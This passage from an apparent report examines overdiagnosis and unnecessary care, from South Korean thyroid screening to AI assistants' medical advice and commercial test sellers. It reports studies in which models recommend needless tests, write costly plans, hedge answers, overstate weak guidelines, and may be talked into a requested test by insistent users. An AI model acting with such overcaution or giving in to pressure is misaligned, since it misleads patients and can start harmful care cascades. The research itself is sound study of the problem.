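A jump like that could mean that the disease became more common, that doctors found dangerous cancers earlier, or that they found cancers that would never have caused trouble. The death rate helps to tell these apart. If dangerous cancers had become ten times as common, deaths should have risen too, unless treatment improved at just the rate needed to offset the increase. If ultrasound had caught cancers that used to kill people, deaths should have fallen. Welch told The ASCO Post, in *South Korean Study Sparks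 Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, that if screening were saving lives, the death rate would fall or rise more slowly, "but not stay perfectly flat." The flat death rate leaves harmless cancers as the main explanation.

Autopsy studies have found thyroid cancer in over a third of older adults who died of something else, according to SkepDoc's *The Screening Test That Caused an Epidemic*. Sensitive scans can therefore lead to cancer diagnoses in many healthy people, even when every image is read correctly.

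Differences by income also suggest overdiagnosis. Lung cancer and stroke, which are dangerous whether or not anyone screens for them, were less common among richer Koreans and killed fewer of them. Thyroid cancer was diagnosed more often in the rich, who had more screening and more surgical complications, but it killed more of the poor. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports this comparison.

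About nine in ten Korean patients with thyroid cancer had surgery soon after diagnosis. Around two-thirds had the whole gland removed and must take replacement hormone for life. Some of the operations were necessary, but surgeons could not tell which. Among more than 15,000 patients who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, in which damage to small neighbouring glands disturbs the body's calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Oh and colleagues count 116,556 patients who had surgery for cancers found between 2011 and 2013. At those rates, about 12,800 would have had hypoparathyroidism and 2,300 a paralysed vocal cord.

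The death rate was not quite flat. Oh and colleagues found that it had been falling since 2002 in men and 2004 in women, and that diagnoses of cancer that had spread to distant organs fell from 2010, so earlier detection may have helped some people. The American Thyroid Association's *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public* adds that cancers found without screening also rose, by 18.7%, so some of the increase may have been real. Neither finding comes close to explaining a tenfold rise in diagnoses.

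Diagnoses then fell, from 115.0 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, according to insurance records (these rates are higher than the registry's partly because the researchers calculated them differently). The fall began before the public debate of 2014, and Oh and colleagues suspect that new guidelines on which thyroid lumps to investigate started it. The usual account, described in MDedge's *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions*, credits a group of doctors who campaigned against thyroid screening in print and on television. Their campaign probably sped up the fall.

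Some researchers worry that the correction went too far. According to *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, deaths from the disease were lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, which may mean that doctors overlooked some high-risk patients. Part of the rise could be an artefact of how the study measured deaths. If it measured them among diagnosed patients, the rate would rise when doctors diagnosed fewer harmless cancers, even if no more people died. The concern is still reasonable, and it applies to chatbots too, because advice that discourages needless care can also discourage care that someone needs.

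### The patients who wait

Needless visits may also harm people who never consulted a chatbot. Squires, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have*, list effects linked to crowded emergency departments, including longer stays, more readmissions and more deaths. They cite a 2021 *BMJ* report of an analysis that attributed over 4,000 deaths in England in one year to overcrowding and long delays. The argument is that chatbots would add to these harms if they sent more people with minor complaints to hospital.

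The argument's weak point is its assumption that minor cases cause the crowding. Schull, Kiss and Szalai (2007), in *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times*, tested this assumption with records of 4.1 million visits to 110 emergency departments in Ontario. About half the visits were by people who walked in with a minor problem and went home. For every ten such people who arrived in an eight-hour period, sicker patients stayed 5.4 minutes longer and waited 2.1 minutes longer to see a doctor, an effect the researchers called negligible.

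The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that on a typical shift, sixteen minor cases lengthened the stay of sicker patients by 9.7 minutes, or 4%, while three very sick arrivals lengthened it by 21 minutes. Minor cases need little from the staff and can wait while others go first. Crowding comes largely from a shortage of beds, because patients who need admission stay in the emergency department until a ward has room. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* supports this, since long waits were less common in hospitals with lower bed occupancy.

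Thomas Granchi, who ran an emergency centre in Texas, did not accept the Ontario result and called the comparison with American hospitals "apples and oranges", according to Relias Media's *Study*. Squires and colleagues made a more substantial challenge with a computer simulation of a large English emergency department. Removing all the minor cases, a fifth of arrivals, cut the average stay of everyone else from 239 minutes to 185. Removing only a third of them achieved more than half of that saving, which suggests that a few extra minor cases matter most when a department is already full. Sending minor cases to a GP next door during the day saved 29 minutes.

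The simulation uses four staff members' estimates of how long each task takes, and its results are sensitive to small changes in them. Even with every minor case removed, only 73% of patients got through within four hours, against a national target of 95%. The two studies found effects of different sizes, but in both, most of the delay appears to have other causes. This evidence falls well short of showing that over-referral by chatbots is killing people in emergency departments, though a smaller effect at busy times is plausible.

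Needless referrals may do more harm in booked clinics than in emergency departments. Emergency staff treat the sickest first, but a booked clinic usually fills its slots in order, so a needless appointment can push a sick person's back by a day or a week. People with symptoms but no apparent physical illness already account for about 17% of visits to doctors and more than a third of referrals to specialists, according to McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *In people at low risk for serious illness, diagnostic testing*. Neither Schull's study nor Squires's covers booked clinics, so the harm there is a reasonable inference, without a figure for its size.

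### Do these harms reach people with symptoms?

Defenders of cautious assistants can object that the worst harms in this evidence come from screening, whereas most chatbot users who ask whether to see a doctor have a symptom. The Korean data support this objection. Between 1999 and 2008, 94.4% of the increase came from tumours smaller than 20 millimetres, which doctors found mainly by screening, according to MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*.

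But having a symptom doesn't make unrelated findings less likely. Someone with a harmless stomach ache has about the same chance of a symptomless kidney tumour as anyone else their age, so scanning their abdomen amounts to screening their kidneys. *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora’s box closed?* makes this argument about incidental findings in general. Welch made a similar point about thyroid lumps that doctors find while scanning the arteries of the neck.

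Tests ordered to investigate symptoms can lead to further care for unrelated findings. In a Saudi Arabian hospital, about one in five emergency CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis had an incidental finding, and doctors referred a third of those patients for further evaluation (*Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*). Nearly half of the internists in Ganguli's survey said their most recent cascade of follow-up care had begun with a test to diagnose a complaint.

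The objection does show that the risk is smaller. Korean clinics scanned large numbers of people for a cancer that is extremely common and usually harmless. Chatbot users who are referred needlessly see a doctor about one complaint, and many will have no scan. Even among the patients who had a needless ECG, extra treatment was rare. Ordinary chatbot referrals are therefore unlikely to cause anything like the Korean surge. How often chatbots over-refer is a separate question.

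The remaining danger is concentrated in particular complaints. A needless visit for a cold usually ends with advice to rest, but one for vague chest pain, back pain or a headache can lead to a scan, and chest CTs show something unexpected in nearly half the people who have them. Two assistants with the same over-triage rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on which symptoms they are overcautious about.

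## The case that assistants can reduce unnecessary care

Patients and doctors caused the harms described so far without chatbots, and some people expect assistants to do better. An assistant that sends three in ten healthy people to a clinic still reduces unnecessary care if five in ten would have gone without it. The argument therefore starts with how well people judge symptoms on their own.

### What people decide without help

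Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, analysed the answers of 91 American adults with no medical training who had each read 45 short written cases. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third needed a doctor but not urgently, and a third needed only rest or home treatment. Participants earned $4, plus a $3 bonus if they got more than 58% right.

They recognised 90.5% of the cases that needed professional care but only 46.7% of those that did not, so they would have sent more than half of the self-care cases to a doctor or hospital. They also missed about a third of the emergencies.

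At these rates, the 1,000 people in the first section's invented example, 100 of whom need care, would make 480 unnecessary visits and miss about 10 cases that needed care. The assistant in that example also missed 10 but sent only 270 people to a doctor unnecessarily, so it would have prevented 210 visits.

The real saving is probably smaller. A doctor's visit can cost a morning's pay, so people presumably stay at home more often than their answers to an online survey suggest. If fewer than 30% of those who don't need care would see a doctor without its advice, the same assistant would add visits.

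Kopka and colleagues raise another doubt: even a perfect adviser might prevent few visits, because people who are sure they need a doctor may never ask for a second opinion. Their participants felt certain in 79% of the cases they got wrong, and were more often certain when they were too cautious than when they were not cautious enough. Chatbots may partly avoid this problem because asking one is quick and free. Many users in KFF's poll turned to AI before deciding whether to see a professional.

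The errors also differed between men and women. Women made two over-cautious errors for every under-cautious one, while men made 1.2. Men missed 38% of the emergencies and women missed 24%. An assistant that judged each case well would therefore tend to send more men to hospital and keep more women at home. An assistant that urged caution on everybody would help the men but make the women's over-caution worse.

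Telephone advice lines offer a precedent. Kopka and colleagues cite a study in which advice alone was enough for a third of callers with non-urgent problems, and the emergency department's workload fell by 36%. But in another study they cite, telephone triage was about 71% accurate and under-triaged 12% of cases.

A chatbot has some of the same advantages and is available at any hour. It can ask how long the pain has lasted and whether it is getting worse. It can also spend as long as the user likes explaining why a test is not worth having, which a busy doctor often cannot do. For back pain, it might explain that an MRI often shows a bulging disc that has nothing to do with the pain, and that treating that disc would not help. The estimate cited earlier, that teaching patients about their back pain prevents return visits about as well as testing does, suggests that explanations like this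 can work.

### The coronavirus self-checker

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried automated triage on a very large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it launched an online checker that asked people about their symptoms, exposure to the virus and existing illnesses. A fixed decision tree, updated by medical and public health staff, then selected one of 18 messages. One aim was to keep people who did not need care away from overstretched hospitals.

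*Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker* (Shah, Oyegun and colleagues, 2023) covers 16.7 million completed conversations from the tool's first 13 months. About 69% ended with advice to take no action or to stay home and watch for symptoms. About 29% ended with advice to seek care immediately, which included calling a doctor or an advice line.

The 69% figure makes the checker look more reassuring than it was. Nearly 7.5 million of the 11.6 million stay-at-home messages went to people who said they were not sick, few of whom were likely to be heading to hospital. Among users who were sick or asking on behalf of someone who was, the checker advised staying at home in about 46% of conversations. The share rises to 59% excluding people with life-threatening symptoms, almost all of whom it sent for care.

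That still amounts to four million conversations in which the checker advised a sick person to stay at home when they could have gone to a clinic. Shah and colleagues did not measure what users did next, or whether the advice was right, so the number of visits the checker prevented is unknown. The checker does show that a public agency was willing to reassure millions of strangers at the height of an emergency. It was also simpler than a chatbot, because it dealt with one disease and its designers could read every message it might deliver.

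### Whether models will advise against a test

An assistant can talk people out of unnecessary tests only if it recognises which tests are unnecessary. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman tested whether assistants can do this in a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They started from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid.

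The Hebrew article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) describes how the researchers wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 of the campaign's recommendations. In some, the patient needed no test or treatment, and parallel versions added details that justified one. For example, ordinary back pain does not call for an MRI, but back pain with new numbness and loss of bladder control does. The pairs can identify a model that always advises against a test or treatment as well as one that always recommends it.

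The six commercial models did well at both avoiding unnecessary care and recommending needed care. The Hebrew article *Asking the chatbot whether to get tested?* (Gueta, 2026) reports that they recommended a test or treatment in 5.4% of cases where the patient needed neither, and wrongly advised against one in 0.6% of cases where the patient needed it. If 100 people in 1,000 needed a test, models with these error rates would recommend about 49 unnecessary tests and miss fewer than one that was needed.

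The models did worse than their average on a few services. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that they recommended an unnecessary ECG in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients and an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid lumps found by chance. Laban warned that different chatbots could give sharply conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of unnecessary recommendations ranging from under 10% to 80%.

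Ariel's explanation is that the models learned from medical writing, so their advice reflects doctors' own hesitation. That is plausible, but these are also two of the tests that the previous section linked to care cascades. If 1,000 low-risk people received advice like the models' and everyone advised to have an ECG had one, there would be 283 ECGs and, at the rate seen after routine check-ups, about 17 further tests, visits or other events. A low overall error rate is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the errors involve tests that tend to lead to more care.

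More knowledgeable doctors seem to provide less unnecessary care. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists and nearly 900,000 of their older patients. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on a knowledge test were less likely to receive any of 25 low-value services that year. This is a correlation, and better-informed doctors may differ in other ways, but it gives some reason to expect that models with more medical knowledge will also recommend fewer low-value services.

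### Screening that experts advise against

The Annals scenarios covered 15 recommendations, while *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) covered all 142 that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. The task force is a panel of experts that grades screening tests, preventive drugs and counselling for people without symptoms. Of the 142 recommendations, 22 are against a service, such as thyroid cancer screening for adults without symptoms, the practice behind South Korea's surge in diagnoses.

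For each recommendation, the researchers had a model write a question from someone in the relevant group, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wonders about aneurysm screening. They put the questions to 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three that were tested in both years. Another model then judged twice whether each answer agreed with the task force, and the main results include only cases where the two judgements matched.

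The best model agreed with the task force in 67% of cases in 2025 and in 88% in 2026. The three models that took part in both rounds barely changed, so the gain came from newer models. The results for each grade, with all the models pooled, were as follows:

| Grade | The task force's position | Recommendations | Agreement, 2025 | Agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends, substantial benefit | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
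| B | Recommends, at least moderate benefit | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C | Offer selectively, small benefit | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D | Advises against | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I | Too little evidence to judge | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

The D row, which covers services the task force advises against, matters most for unnecessary care. The models failed to match this advice nearly four times in ten in 2025 and about one time in six in 2026. The 2026 figure includes several weaker models, so the best ones probably did better. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute most mismatches, across all grades, to answers that avoided taking a position, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the model recommended the service.

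The I row is harder to interpret. The task force's position on these services is that nobody knows whether they help, and an answer that lists considerations and suggests asking a doctor does not quite convey that. Some of the mismatches may be differences of wording. Still, the I row covers 58 of the 142 recommendations, and a person who asks about one of these services ought to learn that no one has shown it to help.

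The study's questions were also artificial, and no doctors or members of the public took part, so it can't show whether models do better than the people they might replace.

### Answers that are neither yes nor no

In a separate analysis, Johnson and Gaissmaier sorted the answers into four kinds: for the service, against it, citing insufficient evidence, and equivocating. The last kind included answers that encouraged the user to look for more information or consult someone. Equivocating answers fell from 98% of the total in 2025 to 85% in 2026.

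An answer could match the task force's recommendation and still be equivocal. When a pregnant user asked about breastfeeding counselling, one model's answer listed the benefits of counselling, called the decision personal and suggested talking to her healthcare provider. The task force simply recommends the counselling. Another model's answer, about syphilis screening in pregnancy, began with a plain yes and mentioned the obstetrician only at the end. The judging model did not classify this second answer as equivocal.

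When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a grade instead of advice, it gave the task force's grade for 94% of the recommendations, but its advice to users agreed with the task force only 81% of the time. For GPT-4.1 in 2025, the figures were 86% and 59%. So a good deal of the disagreement comes from how the models talk to people, which developers can change more easily than what the models know.

The wording of the question mattered too. The standard version told the model that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Removing that phrase cut the share of equivocating answers in 2026 from 85% to 51%. The top rate of agreement stayed at 88%, but GPT-5.5 achieved it instead of Claude Opus 4.8, which dropped to 81%. Users who say they know a chatbot is not a doctor may therefore get vaguer answers.

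A vague answer can lead people to ask a doctor about a test even when the model never recommends one. Suppose 1,000 healthy people ask a chatbot about a scan that experts advise against. If it clearly says no, 20 of them still raise the scan with a doctor. If it weighs the pros and cons and suggests talking to a doctor, 100 do. If doctors order the scan for a quarter of those who ask, the clear answer leads to 5 scans and the vague one to 25. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic because doctors often order tests for reassurance when they think disease is unlikely. A study that counted only explicit recommendations would miss this effect.

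There are reasons for a chatbot not to give a flat no every time. The task force's advice applies to defined groups, and a user may not mention a family history that puts them outside those groups. Someone can also raise the question at an appointment they already have, with almost no extra time or expense. Johnson and Gaissmaier say that caution may encourage people to think and to decide together with their doctor, but may also confuse them where clear guidance exists. They call for research on whether cautious answers lead people to seek more information. A better answer to someone the advice covers would say that experts advise against the test, explain why, and name the few circumstances that would change the advice.

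Models can also make the opposite mistake and overstate tentative guidelines. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) wrote a short case for each of 59 statements in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, then asked GPT-5.2 what the guidelines recommended. Three specialists found that 91.5% of its answers matched the guideline's content. But the wording was suitably cautious for only 5 of the 15 weak recommendations, which guideline panels issue when the evidence is thin or patients might reasonably choose differently. The model tended to say that a patient "should" have something the panel had only suggested.

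Firm wording of a weak recommendation for an extra colonoscopy could lead to a procedure that a well-informed patient would have declined, though it would reduce care if the recommendation were against one. Maida and colleagues didn't separate these cases, and they tested each question once on a single model. When they told the model to match its wording to the strength of the evidence, the share of answers with suitable wording rose from 75% to 95%.

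### Models that order more than doctors do

The strongest evidence against the idea that assistants reduce unnecessary care comes from models that write whole treatment plans. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real visits to American clinics and emergency departments, then compared the systems' plans with those of the treating doctors. At Medicare prices, the tests and referrals in the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines.

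Most of the gap came from ordinary visits. Doctors ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but every AI system recommended some in those visits, often a standard set. Systems built for medicine recommended no fewer tests than general chatbots. Telling the systems to consider cost narrowed the gap but did not close it. Aran warned of "defensive medicine at scale".

The Stanford result seems to contradict the Annals study, but the two studies tested different tasks. The Annals scenarios concerned services that medical societies had publicly advised against, so the models' training text probably included those warnings. In the Stanford study, a model wrote an open-ended plan, to which a routine blood panel is easy to add. A user who asks "Do I need an MRI for my back?" is closer to the Annals scenarios, while one who asks what should be done about their back is closer to the Stanford task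 and may get a longer list of recommendations.

The Stanford result is also compatible with the NOHARM benchmark, where most errors were omissions, because a model has much less to leave out in an ordinary visit than in a question for a specialist.

The doctors' plans are an imperfect standard for judging the models' plans, because the doctors had examined the patients and the models had only notes. Without an abdominal exam, for example, there is more reason to order a blood test. Some of the extra tests might have found something, and the researchers compared the plans' costs, which does not show how many of the tests were needed. But it's hard to believe that testing was right in every visit where the doctors saw no need for it.

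Smaller studies of cancer care point the same way. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tried two models, small enough to run on a laptop, with a hospital's tumour board, the group of specialists that decides on treatment. One model gave no clear treatment recommendation for 7 of the 17 patients and suggested more examinations instead. The paper also cites an earlier 20-patient study in which ChatGPT-4 asked for significantly more examinations than the doctors had.

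In one case the other model pointed out that nobody had followed up an unrelated abnormality on a scan, and the board added a follow-up examination. Both the researchers and the board considered this an improvement. It is unclear whether the patient benefited, since many care cascades also begin with following up incidental findings.

These were small models, and cancer patients have more to gain from extra tests than most people who consult a chatbot. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) is closer to everyday medicine. It reports that some models tended to recommend unreasonable treatment, particularly for certain diseases, but the models it tested are now old.

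At least one AI system seems to have diagnosed accurately without ordering every possible test. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a comparison in which an AI "diagnostic orchestrator", probably Microsoft's MAI-DxO, improved accuracy at lower cost.

An orchestrator is software that directs one or more models through a task step by step, so its designers can add a step that weighs the price of each test before ordering it. People mostly consult ordinary chatbots, which have no such step. Reaching a diagnosis with fewer tests is also a different skill from recognising that a patient needs none, and the Stanford systems failed at the second.

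### Patients who insist

People who ask about a test often already want it. Ariel told Gueta that unnecessary care comes from both anxious patients who ask for tests and the clinicians who order them. He described a patient with two weeks of stomach pain who wants a colonoscopy, though nothing in the case justifies one. The procedure is invasive, involves sedation and can injure the bowel.

The Annals study did not examine what a model does when such a patient won't accept its first answer. Ariel's impression is that models have become much better at holding to their advice when they recognise a possible danger, but that a user can eventually persuade them to change it. If he is right, they may give in more easily when a user wants a needless test, which rarely looks dangerous, than when a user refuses to go to hospital. The user could then cite the chatbot's agreement when asking a doctor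 to order the test.

Johnson and Gaissmaier came closest to testing this by sending each model a second message that asked it to clarify its answer or be more definite. Agreement with the task force then rose from 88% to 91% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8, but fell from 81% to 80% for GPT-5.5 and from 63% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The follow-up was neutral, though, whereas a frightened person might argue, mention a friend who died of cancer or ask for the same scan a third time.

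## The case that the main danger is the selling of tests and illness

On the fourth view, the main danger is the companies that profit when healthy people worry, rather than overly cautious assistants. The person who asks a chatbot for the same scan a third time may have got the idea from an advertisement. Developers probably want to fix an assistant that refers too many people. A company that sells scans or blood tests earns more from each extra customer, so it has much less reason to discourage people who don't need a test.

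South Korean clinics sold large numbers of thyroid scans without chatbots, and they did not need to lie, because the cancers they found were real.

### Disease mongering

The medical writer Lynn Payer described disease mongering in her 1992 book *Disease-Mongers*, which blamed doctors, drug companies and insurers for making people feel sick. Moynihan, Heath and Henry argued in *Selling sickness*, a 2002 *BMJ* article, that drug companies sponsor the definition of diseases and then promote those diseases to doctors and the public. Company staff, doctors and patient groups often form an informal alliance and run "awareness" campaigns that present a condition as common, serious and treatable, with little mention of the chance that it will go away by itself.

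In 2006, *PLoS Medicine* published a collection of articles on the selling of illness. The lead essay, *The Fight against Disease Mongering* (Moynihan and Henry, 2006), describes how companies may treat an ordinary part of life, such as menopause, as a medical problem, or a risk factor, such as high cholesterol, as a disease in itself. They may also exaggerate how common a condition is, as in the disputed claim that 43% of American women have "female sexual dysfunction".

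Another tactic is to present a mild problem as a serious illness, as happened with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes stomach pain and irregular bowel habits. According to an encyclopedia entry by Moynihan (2012), a communications firm working for a major drug company planned to make doctors and the public see the syndrome as a "credible, common and concrete disease". This would help to sell alosetron, a potentially dangerous drug. People with severe symptoms might accept the drug's risks. But if a campaign like this persuades people with mild symptoms to take it, they face much the same risks for a smaller benefit.

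The other contributors explained why disease mongering is hard to stop. *Combating Disease Mongering* (Heath, 2006) argues that it exploits very old fears of suffering and death. *Disease Mongering in Drug Promotion* (Mintzes, 2006) points out that governments enforce laws against misleading drug advertising unevenly. In 2004, fewer than one country in six had a well-developed system of drug regulation.

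Moynihan and Henry admitted two weaknesses in the critique. They had no agreed way to tell disease mongering from legitimate education, and industry-funded campaigns about HIV had surely been valuable. When Eli Lilly sold its antidepressant Prozac under a new name for premenstrual dysphoric disorder, some people saw a treatment for a serious psychiatric illness and others thought the illness did not exist. Moynihan and Henry also conceded that their beliefs, like those of their opponents, rested more on opinion than on evidence, and they called for studies of how campaigns affect diagnoses, prescriptions and health.

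### Tests on social media

Sellers can now reach healthy people directly, and the product is often a test instead of a drug. In 2023 Kim Kardashian urged her 360 million followers to have a full-body MRI scan, although no evidence shows that these scans benefit people at average risk. In *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis*, Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues (2025) studied how influencers and companies talk about this scan and four other tests. They searched Instagram and TikTok in January 2024 and analysed 982 of the top posts, all from accounts with more than 1,000 followers.

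| Test | Posts | Mention benefits | Mention harms | Mention overdiagnosis or overuse | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-body MRI | 195 | 81% | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| Blood test for many cancers at once | 197 | 99% | 30% | 3% | 45% |
| "Egg timer" hormone test of fertility | 196 | 78% | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| Gut bacteria test | 197 | 91% | 7% | 6% | 88% |
| Testosterone test | 197 | 87% | 5% | 1% | 73% |
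| All | 982 | 87% | 15% | 6% | 68% |

Posts counted as having a financial interest if they visibly included something such as a discount code, a sponsorship or a free test. The odds of mentioning harm were about a quarter as high in these posts as in the others, which works out at roughly 8% of posts against 28%. Posts by doctors mentioned harms more often. Of the 60 posts about the cancer blood test that mentioned possible harms, 39 played them down.

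Nickel and colleagues chose the five tests because experts already worried that they led to overdiagnosis or were overused, so the results do not describe health posts in general. The study also didn't measure whether anyone bought a test after seeing a post, but it shows what a healthy person is likely to read about these tests before asking an assistant. In an earlier study of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, about a third of stories on early-detection tests mentioned harms, twice the share among the social media posts.

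### What a watch can find

Unlike a test bought once, a smartwatch keeps testing its wearer for years. Some watches shine light on the skin to measure the pulse, and alert the wearer to an irregular rhythm that might be atrial fibrillation. This condition can let clots form in the heart, and people who have it are about five times as likely to have a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent clots but make bleeding more likely.

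The Apple Heart Study followed 419,297 people who had not reported having atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, the watch alerted 2,161 of them, or 0.52%, according to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, a 2025 review. The researchers mailed ECG patches to people who got an alert, to wear for up to a week, and 450 sent back usable recordings. The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of those 450 people. But when the watch alerted someone who was wearing a patch, the ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. The figures differ partly because the condition comes and goes, so a patch worn days after the first alert can miss it.

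The alerts were therefore fairly accurate, and rare among the young. Among participants aged 65 or over, 3.2% received an alert, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*. But the study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the alerts helped anyone.

About half a billion smartwatches have this kind of sensor, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, which warns that following up every alert with ECG monitoring would produce a vast amount of data to analyse. At the Apple study's rate, half a billion wearers would receive about 2.6 million alerts in four months.

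A Danish trial called LOOP tested whether finding more atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, recruited 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but had at least one other risk factor for stroke, usually high blood pressure. They randomly assigned a quarter of them to have a small heart monitor implanted under the skin. If the monitor recorded an episode lasting six minutes or more, the researchers recommended an anticoagulant. The other participants had their usual care. After a median of more than five years, the results per 1,000 people were:

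| Outcome | Implanted monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 318 | 122 |
| Started an anticoagulant | 296 | 131 |
| Had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body | 45 | 56 |
| Had a major bleed | 43 | 35 |

Monitoring nearly tripled diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, but neither the fall in strokes nor the rise in bleeding was statistically significant. Svendsen and colleagues suggested that "not all atrial fibrillation is worth screening for".

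Monitoring may still be useful. The trial was large enough to detect a 35% fall in strokes, but it measured a 20% fall, with a margin of error from a 39% fall to a 5% rise. If the differences in the table are real, monitoring 1,000 people prevented 11 strokes or clots, caused 8 or 9 major bleeds and put about 165 more people on an anticoagulant. Many people in their seventies might accept that trade, since a stroke often does more lasting damage than a bleed. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, a 2026 review, reports that most of the episodes the monitors found were brief. The trial did not test whether people with longer episodes gain more from treatment.

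A Swedish trial, STROKESTOP, tested a less intensive method and found a small overall benefit. It randomly assigned 28,768 residents aged 75 or 76 to be invited for screening or not (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021, *Screening for atrial fibrillation*). About half of those invited accepted, and they recorded their heart rhythm with a handheld device twice a day for two weeks.

Both trials enrolled older people, whereas the average participant in the Apple study was 41. Younger people have far fewer strokes, so diagnosing atrial fibrillation in them can prevent fewer. But a watch checks the pulse only at intervals and probably misses many of the short episodes that an implanted monitor catches, so the atrial fibrillation it does find may matter more. People who buy a watch for its step counter are screened too, although neither the European Society of Cardiology nor the US Preventive Services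 Task Force recommends screening everyone, according to *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence*.

### How assistants connect to the sellers

Assistants have started to read these results. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Fortune reported that the company wanted to become the interface between industries, including healthcare, and their customers. The version OpenAI released to American users in July can read Apple Health data and medical records from US hospital systems and One Medical, a chain of clinics that Amazon owns. It also connects to Function Health, which sells memberships built around laboratory tests. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that watches and rings from makers such as Garmin, WHOOP and Oura can pass data through Apple Health.

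That help page also says ChatGPT may send "proactive updates", for example when it detects a new trend in someone's Apple Health data. The assistants discussed so far only answered people who already had a question, but one that sends updates can raise a worry its user did not have, much as a watch does.

Function Health has made similar deals across the industry. In August 2026 it began letting members bring more than 160 lab results and their clinicians' notes into ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity (Pennic, *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity*, 2026). It announced a link to Meta's personal AI agent in September (Function Health, *Function Now Connects to Meta's Muse*, 2026) and a partnership with Google Health in October (Function Health, *Function and Google join forces to connect daily habits*, 2026).

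If each of 160 tests flagged 5% of healthy people, a healthy member would have about eight abnormal results. This is a rough estimate, because real tests overlap and some have no fixed normal range. But almost every member would have an abnormal result to ask an assistant about, and an assistant that suggested checking each one with a doctor could start several care cascades for one person.

Function also sells some of the next steps after a test. In November it added personalised action plans, specialist booking and supplement suggestions, according to Pennic (2026), in *Function Health Launches Personalized Action Plans, In-Network Specialist Booking, SuppCo Integration*. One company can now sell the test, interpret the result and arrange what follows. Apple has moved in a similar direction. People who have no recent lab results to add to its upgraded Health app can use the app to buy a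 $119 blood panel from the laboratory company Quest without a doctor's order, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Health & Quest team up for $119 blood panel* (2026).

These links create an incentive, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any other major assistant recommends tests because its maker or a partner profits from them. A connection that lets users import their own results is not a payment for referrals. A high rate of recommended tests would not prove commercial steering either, since the AI systems in the Stanford study recommended far more testing than the doctors did even though they weren't selling anything.

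According to Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, Apple began a study of health AI in November and plans to recruit 200,000 Americans. The study may provide better evidence on how people use these tools. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, supplies the technology. Apple has a stake in the findings because it sells watches and now offers blood tests through its app.

### Advertising beside the answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. It has since extended them to other countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. At first, ads could not appear near health topics, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and TechInformed reported that OpenAI excluded health advertisers altogether.

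OpenAI has since relaxed the second rule. Under the 20 November version of its *Ad policies* (2026), it may approve health advertisers in the United States case by case. The permitted categories include medical tests, wearables, supplements, hospitals and urgent care clinics. They also include "disease awareness campaigns without policy advocacy", the kind of promotion that Moynihan, Heath and Henry criticised in 2002. OpenAI still generally prohibits health ads outside the United States.

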